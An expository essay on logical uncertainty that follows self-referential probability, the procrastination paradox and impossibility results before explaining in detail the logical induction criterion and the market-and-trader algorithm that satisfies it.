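One theory extends Saul Kripke's theory of truth, in which the liar is neither true nor false. It gives some sentences only a range of probabilities, and in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* the range for some of them is the whole interval from 0 to 1. This gives up some of the laws of probability. For example, "the liar is true or it is not" no longer has probability 1. In return, introspection can survive if one restates it with a truth predicate. A second theory gives the reasoner a set of probability assignments instead of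 one. Some philosophers already do this for people whose evidence is too weak to support exact numbers.

The third theory keeps both classical logic and ordinary probability, but has no single interpretation of the language. It revises the interpretation repeatedly, in an infinite sequence, and it is hard to say which stage is correct. In *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth*, Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb (2018) derive probabilities for sentences that mention truth from how often each sentence holds in such a sequence. The liar sentence alternates between true and false from one stage to the next, so it holds half the time. They can also make the probability of a sentence always equal the probability that it is true.

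For MIRI's purposes, giving a sentence a range from 0 to 1 has much the same drawback as calling it undefined, because neither helps an agent compare two actions. The 2013 scheme gives every sentence one number and keeps classical logic, which makes it the more natural choice for an agent that calculates expected utilities. How useful it is to such an agent depends on what it lets the agent conclude about its successors.

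### Whether it lets an agent trust its successor

When Yudkowsky announced the result, he cautioned that it did not yet resolve the Löbian obstacle, and that doing so would take a computable version of the theory and a worked example of an agent that modifies itself. *Procrastination in Probabilistic Logic*, a 2014 working paper by Fallenstein, discusses the return of the procrastination paradox, in which an agent keeps putting off pressing a button and never presses it.

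*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* reports that Christiano's logic fails this test and gives a similar proof for a simpler relative of it, a reflective oracle, which answers questions about the probable outputs of programs that may themselves consult the oracle. The proof uses an endless line of agents. Each agent must press a button if the oracle's probability that a later agent will press it is below 1, and is otherwise free to press it or not. If the probability that a given agent or a later one presses the button were below 1, the probability that a later one does would also be below 1. The given agent would then have to press the button, making the first probability 1, which is a contradiction. So at every point in the line, the oracle must assign probability 1 to the button being pressed by that agent or a later one. But then no agent has to press it, and it is consistent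 that none ever does.

The infinitesimals may explain how the same mistake can arise in Christiano's logic. A model that contains infinitesimals also contains whole numbers larger than any ordinary number, so "the button gets pressed at some step" can be true in that model because of a step that no real agent would ever reach.

In a finite line, the last agent has no one to leave the button to, so the problem disappears. Fallenstein suggested keeping the infinite line but making actions matter less the later they happen, and then trying to prove that the agents choose well. Whether this is acceptable depends on the goal. One participant asked whether a wonderful civilization that eventually dies could, if it lasted long enough, be almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely. Someone who thinks it couldn't can't accept making later actions matter less. Another participant found it hard to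 take the paradox seriously because so many methods of reasoning fail on infinite problems.

The paradox shows that the 2013 scheme cannot serve as a general basis for self-trust, since an agent can be certain that its successors will do something that none of them does. It does not show that the scheme would fail for agents with a deadline or with goals that discount the future. But Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism already allowed agents that rely on proofs to approve successors for goals whose steps they could count, so success in those cases alone would have been a smaller advance than MIRI hoped for.

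Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post found a problem that doesn't need an infinite future. Let K be the sentence "my probability is below 0.1", so that K has probability 0.1. An agent can take option A, which pays 10 if K is false and nothing if K is true, or option B, which pays 5. Option A is worth 9 on average. But suppose the agent judges each option by its expected payoff conditional on choosing that option. If the agent is certain to choose B, it may assign an infinitesimal probability to choosing A. The reflection principle then doesn't constrain the probability of K given that choice, because both of the probabilities involved are too small for the principle to distinguish from zero. The agent may believe that K would probably be true if it chose A, and so choose B, which makes its prediction that it would choose B correct. The principle therefore permits probability assignments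 that lead to bad decisions, and an agent would need a further rule to exclude them.

### An assignment that no one can compute

No program can calculate P. If T is PA, P gives probability 1 to every theorem of PA and 0 to every sentence that PA refutes. No program that always gives an answer can even put all the theorems above one half and all the refuted sentences below it. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) uses Tarski's theorem to show that if a reasoner gives probability 1 to exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, including those PA cannot prove, no formula of arithmetic can even define its probabilities. If one could, "has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth.

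The 2013 scheme thus still assumes logical omniscience, and leaves no room for doubt about the 87,653rd digit of pi. It would also assign a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to a fully described program failing within its first million steps, and an engineer would have to run the program to find out which. Logical inductors provided a computable alternative in 2016. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor's probabilities for liar sentences converge on the threshold.

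## What good probabilities for mathematical statements require

The 2013 scheme describes a reasoner that has finished thinking. A reasoner that is still thinking needs other standards, and nobody had a theory from which to derive them. Garrabrant and colleagues note that it was not even clear what would count as a solution. Researchers therefore listed properties that good reasoning about mathematics seems to have and tried to find out which of them could hold at the same time.

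Many of these properties are much older than MIRI. I. J. Good suggested in 1950 that a reasoner with limited time could meet a weakened form of coherence. In 1964 Haim Gaifman worked out what coherence means for probabilities over all the sentences of a formal language. In 1967 the statistician L. J. Savage wanted a theory that accounts for the effort of thinking, and Ian Hacking looked for a weaker version of the betting argument for coherence. The usual version is too demanding, as Ellery Eells noted in 1990, because a bookmaker can guarantee a profit by knowing one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. For example, a bookmaker who has looked up the 87,653rd digit of pi can take money from anyone who bets on it at one in ten, even though those odds are sensible.

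### What a good reasoner should do

The most basic requirement is that the probabilities be computable, meaning that a program should be able to produce them and keep refining them. In the usual setup, the program takes a sentence and a whole number n, which counts the rounds of computation so far, and returns a probability. For "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7", it might return 0.1 after ten rounds and exactly 0 or 1 after a million. This requirement alone rules out the 2013 scheme.

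Coherence in the limit requires that the values these probabilities approach as n grows be coherent, with every theorem at 1. It allows the probabilities to contradict each other along the way. For example, if a program prints exactly one number for each input, a reasoner could give 100% to both "it prints 0 when given 7" and "it prints 1 when given 7", as long as it corrected itself after running the program.

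Good's idea of approximate coherence is meant to exclude this. The program clearly can't print both 0 and 1, so the two probabilities should add up to at most 1 long before anyone knows what it prints.

Savage's requirement is that a reasoner learn statistical patterns. Without better information, it should give a statement a probability equal to the rate at which similar statements are true. This is why each possible value of an unknown digit of pi gets a probability of 10%. Similarly, if a program returns an error on one input in ten, with no visible pattern, the reasoner should give a 10% probability to an error on the next input.

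Non-dogmatism means never settling on probability 0 or 1 for a statement without a proof or disproof. A reasoner that updates by Bayes' theorem can never move away from either value, whatever the evidence. A reasoner that accepts PA should therefore stay unsure whether PA is consistent. In 2012 Demski added a stronger version, which requires a probability above zero that all of a theory's axioms are true together. PA has infinitely many axioms, since induction needs a separate one for each property. If a reasoner gave each axiom an independent probability of 99%, its probability that they were all true would be zero, and it could never come to believe PA.

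Gaifman wanted belief in a universal claim to approach certainty as the reasoner checks more of its instances and finds no exception. A universal claim says that every number has some property, and here a finite calculation must be able to check that property for each number. "This program never stops" is such a claim, because one can check that the program is still running after one step, after two steps, and so on.

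### Why no program can do all of this

Will Sawin and Abram Demski found a conflict among these requirements at a MIRI workshop in July 2013, and MIRI released their report in December 2014. They proved that if a reasoner's probabilities are computable and reasonably coherent, and it comes to believe every true universal claim, it must give arbitrarily low probabilities to some true statements that say that for every number there is another number that stands in some relation to it. "Every request to this server eventually gets an answer" has that form.

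A sentence about the reasoner itself shows how the conflict arises. Let L be the sentence "after every round, there is a later round in which this reasoner's probability for L is below 1%". Suppose L is false. Then for some round N, the claim "from round N onwards, the probability for L is at least 1%" is true. This claim is universal, and one can check each instance by running the reasoner's program, so by Gaifman's demand the reasoner approaches certainty about it. But the claim implies that L is false, so coherence pushes the probability for L towards 0 and hence below 1%, which contradicts the claim.

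So L is true, and the reasoner's probability for it drops below 1% again and again. If the probability converges, its limit is at most 1%, so the reasoner ends up almost rejecting a true sentence. The same argument works with one in a million in place of 1%.

Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that computability, coherence in the limit and Gaifman's demand cannot all hold at once. If the reasoner must also be non-dogmatic, computability and Gaifman's demand rule out even a very weak form of coherence. Marcus Hutter and colleagues had advocated both Gaifman's demand and a form of non-dogmatism in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), and Sawin and Demski's result implies that no program can even approximate the probabilities defined in that paper.

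A machine's probabilities must be computable, so another requirement has to be dropped, and MIRI's later work dropped Gaifman's. A reasoner that is coherent in the limit still approaches certainty about every universal claim that its theory can prove. But some true universal claims have no proof in that theory. If a program never stops and the theory can't prove it, the reasoner may watch the program run forever without becoming certain that it will go on running. An engineer's claim that "this controller never opens the gate during a flood" could in principle be of this kind, and then no amount of simulated operation would be sure to bring the reasoner to certainty.

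### Two properties that MIRI could achieve only separately

The remaining requirements might still be compatible, and in 2015 and 2016 MIRI worked on two of them, approximate coherence and statistical learning. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) proposed the Benford test as a minimum standard for statistical learning. The test uses a sequence of numbers that soon become too large to compute: 27, then 7,625,597,484,987, then a tower of exponents made of more than seven trillion 3s, and so on. Benford's law, a regularity in the leading digits of many collections of numbers, suggests that about 30.1% of the sequence should begin with a 1. A reasoner passes if its probability that the nth number begins with a 1 approaches this value as n grows. A more general test requires the right probability for any similar sequence of statements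 whose truth values look like independent tosses of a biased coin. Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that passes this general test.

In 2016 Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor treated the problem as forecasting with delayed feedback. A forecaster sees the results of small computations and must predict the results of larger ones, which may arrive very late. If the delays grow exponentially, a forecaster that has made a million predictions may have seen only about a dozen results. With such delays, no method can guarantee that its average score will catch up with that of the best forecaster in a group. The three therefore scored forecasters only on predictions spaced far enough apart that each result arrives before the forecaster makes the next scored prediction. Their algorithm converges on the best possible predictions if one of the forecasters it consults already makes them.

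*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) defines a form of approximate coherence based on patterns that a program can recognize quickly. Suppose a program writes out three endless lists of statements, and the time it needs to reach the nth entry grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Suppose also that, for every n, one can prove that exactly one of the three nth entries is true. After n rounds of thinking, an inductively coherent reasoner must give those three entries probabilities whose sum approaches 1 as n grows. Two smaller conditions are that the probability of a contradiction must approach 0 and that, if each entry in a list written this quickly implies the next, the probability of the nth entry after n rounds must approach a limit.

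These conditions make a reasoner recognize theorems before it can prove them. If a quickly written list contains only theorems and the other two lists repeat the contradiction "0=1", then exactly one entry is true at each position. Since the contradictions' probabilities approach 0, the theorems' probabilities must approach 1, even if their shortest proofs become far too long to find in n rounds.

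The algorithm in *Inductive Coherence*, adapted from one of Demski's, draws programs at random, with short ones more likely, and treats the output of each as a list of claims. It accepts a list unless it finds a contradiction with the lists it has already accepted. The probability of a statement is the chance that it ends up among the accepted claims. If a short program prints only theorems of some kind, enough random draws will almost certainly include it. True claims can be rejected only because of false ones accepted earlier, and longer searches for contradictions expose those false claims. The algorithm therefore comes to accept the theorems without having proved each one.

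Inductive coherence does not ensure reasonable probabilities for the digits of pi. For each n, exactly one of the ten statements from "the nth digit is 0" to "the nth digit is 9" is true, and a program can quickly write them all down. An inductively coherent reasoner must therefore give them probabilities that add up to nearly 1, but it could give almost all of that probability to 9. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that they had no reason to expect their reasoner to arrive at 10% for each digit.

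In August 2015, Garrabrant asked in the forum post *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* whether one reasoner could both satisfy this definition and pass the general Benford test. The answer was still unknown when Soares announced the two 2016 papers in MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*. The methods that worked for one property did not seem to help with the other. Soares also pointed out that statistical learning is itself difficult, because a reasoner has to work out which claims count as similar before it can use how often they are true.

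### What the outside reviewers objected to

Open Philanthropy sent both 2016 papers, among others, to anonymous reviewers, and most of the reviews were unenthusiastic. One external reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* saw no reason to think its conditions were the right ones for describing or helping people with limited time. Another reviewer wanted natural examples where the algorithm gives sensible probabilities and earlier methods do not. The algorithm's running time is also doubly exponential, so each additional round roughly squares it.

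A more damaging objection was that someone who has to act now needs to know how close today's probability is to its final value, and the first reviewer strongly suspected that no program could work this out in general. An Open Philanthropy staff reviewer made a related point about safety. An inductively coherent reasoner can be certain of something false and unproved, as long as it would eventually correct itself, while a reasoner that misses many patterns could be perfectly safe if it were well calibrated. This reviewer thought it more useful to study known faults in working systems, such as the tendency of Q-learning, a popular learning algorithm, to overestimate how well things will go.

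Reviewers of the paper on delayed feedback were harsher. One found errors in the proof of its main theorem, but suspected the proof was repairable with considerable effort. They also thought it close to self-defeating to assume unlimited computing power when the question arises from a lack of it.

The objection about time seems right. Both papers' guarantees concern limits, so one could replace the first billion rounds of an inductively coherent reasoner with nonsense and it would still meet the definition. This matters a great deal to anyone who wants to rely on a particular probability on a particular day, but less if the aim is to find out which properties can hold together, as it was for MIRI.

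### The Exponential Time Hypothesis as a test case

A conjecture in computer science shows how hard it is to judge such a probability, even after the answer is known. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set so that a certain kind of logical formula comes out true. Trying every setting takes about 2^n steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, is the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. Researchers widely assumed it and derived many results from it.

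OpenAI announced a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) on 26 October 2026, with a proof in Lean, and Anthropic then released its own. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler refutation a month after OpenAI's announcement. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow explained that the exponent in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm grows slightly more slowly than n, so ETH's lower bound fails for every fixed c. He added that the statements people had derived from ETH need not be false. Before the refutation, a coherent reasoner had to give each of these statements at least the probability it gave ETH. Now their probabilities have to rest on other evidence.

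ETH was false all along, so a logically omniscient reasoner would always have given it probability 0. It is harder to say what someone without the proof should have believed. Gasarch had written down the reasons for his own view two years earlier, and published them in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). He compared ETH with the better-known conjecture that P ≠ NP, which says that some problems with easily checked solutions have no fast method for finding one. He noted that many people had looked for better algorithms in both cases and failed. For P ≠ NP, he found it more compelling that a fast algorithm for satisfiability problems like 3-SAT would give fast algorithms for every problem with easily checked solutions. He wished he had a comparable theorem in support of ETH.

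The record of settled questions also favoured ETH. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity (2018) that the field had seen no major surprises since the early 1990s, although some proofs of unsurprising results had come unexpectedly. Specialists with the same evidence still disagreed about how likely P ≠ NP was. The complexity theorist Ryan Williams gave a 20% chance that it was false, which Fortnow considered nearly 20 percentage points too high. ETH implies P ≠ NP, so anyone who shared Williams's estimate could coherently give ETH a probability of at most 80%.

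Testing algorithms on actual formulas would not have helped. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm only does exhaustive search unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store such a formula. Gaifman's demand would not have helped either, because ETH is a claim about what every possible algorithm does on ever larger inputs, which can't be checked number by number.

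Barak's *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity* (2012) argues against refusing to give probabilities to open conjectures, because science can be too sceptical and refusing to judge throws away evidence. But people can assume a conjecture without being confident in it. The abstract of the Institute for Advanced Study's *A Tutorial on the Likely Worst-Case Complexities of NP-Complete Problems* recommends studying ETH because it has many consequences whether it is true or false. Given both points, a probability somewhat above one half would have been easy to defend, and so would 80%, but 99% would have been harder to justify when the main evidence was that people had not found an algorithm.

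The refutation alone can't show that any of these numbers was badly calibrated, except a probability of exactly 1. A fifth of the statements to which a well-calibrated person gives 80% are false, and ETH may have been one of them. *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability* (Hosni and Landes, 2023) uses the term "singular" for events that happen only once, such as the outcome of one's own wedding, and contrasts them with events that very many trials can test. A single conjecture is more like the wedding, but its refutation still provides some evidence about calibration. Someone who habitually gives 99% to false conjectures is making a mistake, and one refutation is 20 times as likely if the person's 99% should have been 80%.

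A larger sample would give a better test, and Gasarch had a slightly larger one. Two more of his favourite conjectures were disproved in the same month. One was that there is no substantially faster way than the known one to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and the other was the same claim about finding the shortest routes between all points in a network. A fourth, the Unique Games Conjecture, turned out to be true, which left him "1-for-4". If he had given each of the four an independent probability of 90%, the chance of getting at most one right would have been only about 1 in 270. At 50% each, it would have been nearly 1 in 3.

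But the three conjectures didn't fail independently. All three rested largely on researchers not having found better algorithms, so one misjudgment of how strong that evidence was could explain all three failures. The sample is also biased. As Fortnow pointed out in 2018, showing that a problem is easier than people thought takes one algorithm, while showing that it is hard means ruling out infinitely many. False conjectures about hardness therefore tend to be settled sooner than true ones, and someone scored only on settled questions will look more overconfident than they are.

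## The logical induction criterion and the algorithm that meets it

Later in 2016, Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor found a single method with both of the properties that MIRI had achieved only separately. They required only that a program be able to compute the probabilities, and that no bettor with limited computing power be able to make unlimited money from them at limited risk. They call the second condition the logical induction criterion. Approximate coherence, statistical learning and most of the other properties on the list of requirements follow from these two conditions. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still presents the criterion as one answer to how an agent should assign probabilities to statements it has neither proved nor disproved.

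### A weaker Dutch book argument

The criterion is based on a weaker form of an argument by Frank Ramsey (1931) and Bruno de Finetti (1937). They treated a person's probability for a statement as the price at which the person will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. Suppose someone gives 60% to "it will rain tomorrow" and also 60% to "it will not rain tomorrow". A bookmaker can sell them both tickets for $1.20 in total and will pay out $1 whether or not it rains. A set of bets that loses money in every case is called a Dutch book, and only people with coherent probabilities are safe from one.

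Eells objected that this asks too much of anyone who isn't logically omniscient. Garrabrant and colleagues respond by keeping the bets but restricting the bookmaker, whose strategy must come from a program that runs in polynomial time. A bookmaker who has looked up a digit of pi may profit for a while, but the reasoner fails the criterion only if the bookmaker's profits can grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded.

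### Prices, worlds and traders

Each day stands for one round of thinking, in which the reasoner gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1. A price of 0.75 means that the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of 75% and will buy or sell any number of shares in it at 75 cents each. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The sequence of daily prices is a market, and a single program must be able to compute it.

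One can picture the market as a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a new column each day. This separates what the reasoner has already worked out from what it could work out with more time. For example, most people know that 1+1+1+1 is even, but they have to count the ones in a much longer sum.

A deductive process runs alongside the market. It is a slowly growing list of proved statements, which is finite on any given day and from which statements are never removed. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters. Another example is a shared database to which mathematicians submit computer-checked proofs.

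A world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is consistent with the proofs so far if it makes every sentence on the day's list true and follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not". For example, if it makes A true, it must make "A or B" true. Such a world can still be mathematically impossible. Until the deductive process settles the 87,653rd digit of pi, some consistent worlds make it a 7 and others do not. The models in the 2013 scheme already obey every theorem, but here the deductive process rules out impossible worlds only as it produces proofs. For any finite set of sentences, a computer can check which combinations of true and false remain.

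A trader is a rule that buys and sells shares in sentences at the reasoner's current prices. For each day, it has a formula that takes the prices up to and including that day and gives the number of shares to buy in each sentence, with negative numbers for sales. In one of the paper's examples, a trader compares the price of a sentence A with the price of "not not A". If A costs 40 cents and "not not A" costs 55, the trader buys 0.15 shares of A and sells 0.15 shares of "not not A", taking in 2.25 cents. The shares cancel out in every world, so the trader keeps this profit whatever A means and whether or not it is true.

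A trader is polynomial-time if a program can write down its formula for day n in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The program does not have to calculate the prices that go into the formula.

To judge a trader, one adds its cash to the value of its shares, which depends on the world. Suppose a trader buys four shares of "1+1=2" at 90 cents, and sells three shares of "1+1≠2" at 5 cents and one share of Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 98 cents. It has paid a net $2.47. Once the deductive process has listed "1+1=2", the trader is $1.53 ahead in worlds where Goldbach's conjecture is false and 53 cents ahead in worlds where it is true.

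Garrabrant and colleagues call these figures plausible assessments of the trader's net worth when the world is consistent with the proofs so far. A trader exploits the market if its plausible net worths, across every day and every world consistent with that day's list, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A market meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

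### Two ways to exploit a market

Suppose that a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share each day, and the deductive process first lists the sentence on day 100. After 99 days the trader has spent $49.50. Its shares are worthless in worlds where "1+1=2" is false, so its lowest plausible net worth is −$49.50. On day 100 the deductive process rules out those worlds, and the trader's 100 shares, which cost $50, are worth $100. From then on the trader gains 50 cents a day in every remaining world, so it exploits the market. The market can prevent this only by raising its price.

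The other example involves two sentences, A and B. PA can prove "A or B", but it can't prove either sentence alone. A trader buys 10 shares of A at 20 cents and 10 shares of B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Before PA proves "A or B", both sentences might be false and the trader might lose the whole $5. After the proof, at least one of them is true in every remaining world, so the shares are worth at least $10 and the trader is at least $5 ahead. If the prices stay the same and the trader keeps buying, it exploits the market, even though neither A nor B is ever proved.

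This second example shows why the definition values shares by worlds instead of waiting for a proof. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, point out that prices in a market that paid out only on proofs would estimate whether a sentence is provable, not whether it is true. If PA proves nothing false, it proves neither "PA is consistent" nor the negation. Shares in both would be worthless in such a market, although one of them must be true. When shares are valued by worlds, traders push the two prices towards a total of $1.

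The definition used in this solution assumes classical logic. *Market Logic I*, a later post on LessWrong, argues that logical induction therefore gives no independent reason to reason by classical logic or classical probability. An earlier draft of the theory used a trading rule instead of the worlds. Anyone holding equal amounts of A and "not A" could exchange them for cash. With A at 50 cents and "not A" at 45, a trader could buy one share of each for 95 cents and exchange them for $1. That rule also assumes that exactly one of the two sentences is true. According to the post, Sam Eisenstat has worked out a version based on intuitionistic logic, which does not assume this, and there the two prices need not add up to $1. The objection is fair, but it matters more to the philosophy of logic than to an engineer who is unsure what a program will do, since classical logic is not in dispute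 there.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also object that the framework ignores the structure of statements about "some number" or "every number". The worlds do treat each such statement as a single unit. But the deductive process will eventually list "if 5 has this property, then some number has it", and from then on that sentence is true in every remaining world.

### Why trades must change smoothly with prices

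The definition also requires a trader's formula to be continuous, so a tiny change in a price can cause only a tiny change in the trade. Without this condition, sentences about the market itself would cause trouble.

The sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents" is true if its price is below 50 cents, and anyone who buys a share then gains more than 50 cents. If the price is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false, and anyone who sells a share gains at least 50 cents. A trader that buys below 50 cents and sells otherwise would therefore profit at every possible price.

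A continuous trader has to switch gradually from buying to selling as the price rises. It might buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one share at 51 cents or more, and trade proportionally smaller amounts in between. At exactly 50 cents it does nothing, so there is a price at which it makes no money. In effect, traders have access to prices only to finite precision, as the reasoner in the 2013 scheme does to its own probabilities.

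This condition can be imposed in more than one way. *Market Logic I* uses strategies that can give a range of trades at a single price. A trader can then buy below 3 cents and sell above it, as long as its strategy at exactly 3 cents allows buying, selling and anything in between. Suitable prices then exist by Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which the 2013 scheme also used.

### MarketMaker

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor. They prove this by constructing an algorithm with three parts. The first part, MarketMaker, protects the market against a single trader, and it can read that trader's formula for the day in advance.

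Suppose that the formula mentions ten sentences. A choice of ten prices is then a point in a ten-dimensional cube. MarketMaker relies on a rule for adjusting prices:

new price = old price + number of shares the trader buys at the old prices,

with anything above 1 cut to 1 and anything below 0 raised to 0. Adding shares to prices is odd, as the paper admits, but it works. The rule turns each point of the cube into another point of the cube, and because the trader's formula is continuous, so is the rule. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that any such rule leaves at least one point where it is.

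At that point, no price changes, so for each sentence the trader either makes no trade, buys shares at $1, or sells shares at $0. The trader can't gain by buying at $1, because a share is never worth more than that. If it sells at $0, it receives nothing and may have to pay out later. The trader therefore gains nothing from the day's trades in any world.

One can work this out by hand for a single sentence. Suppose a trader buys 0.5 − p shares when the price is p. At 30 cents, it would buy 0.2 shares and gain 14 cents if the sentence is true. At 80 cents, it would sell 0.3 shares and gain 24 cents if the sentence is false. The rule turns any price p into p + (0.5 − p), which is 0.5, so the only price it leaves unchanged is 50 cents, where the trader buys nothing.

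A trader that buys 2 − p shares still buys one share at a price of $1, so no price makes it stop. The rule turns p into p + (2 − p), which is 2, and cuts this to 1. MarketMaker therefore aims for a price of $1. The trader pays $1 for its share, then breaks even if the sentence is true and loses the dollar if it is false.

The sentence in that last example could be "1+1=3", and MarketMaker would still price it at about $1, because its prices are purely defensive and use no information about what is true. *Defensive forecasting*, a 2005 paper, contains an early form of the idea. It describes a game in which a player called Skeptic announces a continuous betting strategy each round, and another player, Forecaster, then announces a probability. Forecaster can always keep Skeptic's capital from growing, whatever happens. If Skeptic would bet nothing at some probability, Forecaster can choose that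 one. Otherwise Skeptic bets in the same direction at every probability, and Forecaster can choose 0 or 1, whichever leaves Skeptic nothing to gain, as MarketMaker does with the trader that buys 2 − p shares.

The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, which a program cannot write down in full. On day n, MarketMaker therefore accepts any rational prices at which the trader gains at most 2^−n dollars in every world. It tries one list of prices after another, and to test a list it only has to check the possible combinations of true and false for the sentences in the formula. For the trader that buys 0.5 − p shares, any price from about 32 to 68 cents works on day 3, when the permitted gain is 12.5 cents. By day 10, the price has to be within about 0.2 cents of 50.

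The permitted gains are ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on, which always add up to less than $1. The trader therefore never gets more than a dollar ahead in any world, no matter how long it trades, so it can't exploit the market.

### Budgeter and TradingFirm

There are infinitely many polynomial-time traders, and MarketMaker can handle only one. The rest of the algorithm combines them all into a single trader that exploits the market if any of them does. In a comment on Yuan's post, Oscar Cunningham calls this combined trader a "super-bookie".

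If everyone's trades were simply added up, one trader's losses could hide another's gains. For example, if one trader gains $1 a day and another loses $2 a day, their total falls by $1 a day, even though the first trader is exploiting the market. Budgeter prevents this by giving each trader a fixed budget of b dollars.

Budgeter leaves a trader's trades alone until the trader could have lost its whole budget in some world consistent with the proofs so far. If a day's trade would take the trader's losses past its budget in such a world, Budgeter shrinks the trade. Suppose that a trader with a budget of $10 has already lost $6 in one such world, and that today's trade would lose it another $8 there. It has $4 left, so Budgeter cuts the trade in half, or by more if another world requires it. From the next day on, Budgeter replaces all the trader's trades with zero.

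Budgeter shrinks the trade gradually because the possible loss depends on today's prices, which MarketMaker has not yet chosen, and the combined formula must be continuous in those prices. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give a shorter version of the algorithm in which the market rejects any order that a trader might be unable to afford. This version conveys the idea well, but taken literally, it could make a trade vanish suddenly at some price, and Brouwer's theorem would no longer apply.

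Budgeter stops a trader that might have lost its money, even if a later proof shows that the trader was winning. The trader that bought "1+1=2" at 50 cents was down $49.50 in the worst plausible world before the proof arrived. With a $49 budget, Budgeter would have stopped it just before it succeeded, but a $50 budget would have been enough. For every exploiting trader, some budget is large enough, because the trader's plausible net worth never falls below a fixed amount, but nobody can tell in advance how large that budget is.

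TradingFirm solves this by using every budget. It also needs a list of all polynomial-time traders, but no general method can determine whether a program runs in polynomial time. TradingFirm therefore lists every pair of a program and a polynomial. On day n, it runs the program in a pair for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program has produced a valid formula by then, TradingFirm uses it. Otherwise, it makes no trade for that pair. Every polynomial-time trader appears on this list.

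The trader in place k on the list joins on day k. TradingFirm runs it with a budget of $1, again with a budget of $2, and so on, and multiplies the trades of the copy with budget b by 2^−(k+b). For example, the third trader's copy with a budget of $4 has a weight of 1/128. The weights add up to 1. If every copy lost its entire budget, TradingFirm would lose only $2 in total, because the weights shrink much faster than the budgets grow.

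A program can calculate this seemingly infinite sum because only n traders have joined by day n, and each can have lost only a limited amount so far. All copies of a trader with budgets above that limit make identical trades, so the program can add their weights together and treat them as one copy.

### Why no trader can win

Each day, TradingFirm computes its trading formula from the earlier prices, and MarketMaker then sets the new prices so that this formula gains almost nothing. The resulting sequence of prices is a logical inductor. To prove this, suppose some polynomial-time trader exploited the market. If its budget were large enough, Budgeter would not change its trades, so TradingFirm would receive a fixed fraction of its unlimited profits. The other copies could cost TradingFirm at most $2 in total, so TradingFirm would exploit the market too. But MarketMaker limits TradingFirm's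 total gain to $1, so no such trader exists.

TradingFirm is a program that does not run in polynomial time, so it is not one of the traders on its own list. If it were, the construction might contradict itself. The traders cannot exploit the market because it uses far more computing time than any of them.

The prices are a compromise between the traders. Suppose two traders trade on one sentence at price p. One has two thirds of the weight and buys 0.3 − p shares, and the other has one third and buys 0.9 − p. Their weighted total is 0.5 − p shares, so MarketMaker sets the price near 50 cents, as in the earlier example. If the sentence turns out to be true, the trader with the higher estimate makes money and can place larger trades on later sentences, while the other loses part of its budget. Over time, traders that bet on a real pattern in mathematics gain influence over the prices, and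 those that keep betting against it run out of money.

The algorithm uses the deductive process only in Budgeter, and MarketMaker ignores what has been proved. When "1+1=2" appears on the list of theorems, Budgeter stops considering worlds in which it is false. It therefore no longer counts a possible loss for traders that bought the sentence. Traders that sold it can no longer be right, and they soon exhaust their budgets. With only buyers left, MarketMaker has to raise the price towards $1.

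The deductive process therefore sends the algorithm only messages such as "either sentence 92,305 or sentence 19,666 is true". The sentences do not have to be about mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that some could represent pixels in a webcam image, so that one reasoner would learn about its surroundings and arithmetic at the same time. This would handle empirical and logical uncertainty in a single system, but they left the idea for later work.

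It is much harder to say why the algorithm gives a sentence a particular price on a given day. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter version of the paper, concede that the way the algorithm updates its beliefs is "not very transparent". A price may reflect thousands of weighted traders, none of which has to assess whether the sentence is true.

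### How long it takes

The proof also gives a limit on how much a trader can earn. If the trader in place k never loses b dollars in any plausible world, it can make at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars after joining. This is because TradingFirm receives 1/2^(k+b) of the trader's profits, loses at most $2 elsewhere and never gets more than $1 ahead. In the earlier example of a market where a proof of "1+1=2" arrives on day 100, a trader that starts buying one share a day on that day risks nothing, so a budget of $1 is enough. If it were tenth on the list, it could make at most $6,144, so the price could stay at 50 cents for about 12,000 more days. Each place further down the list doubles that limit, and on any natural list of programs a useful trader would come much later than tenth.

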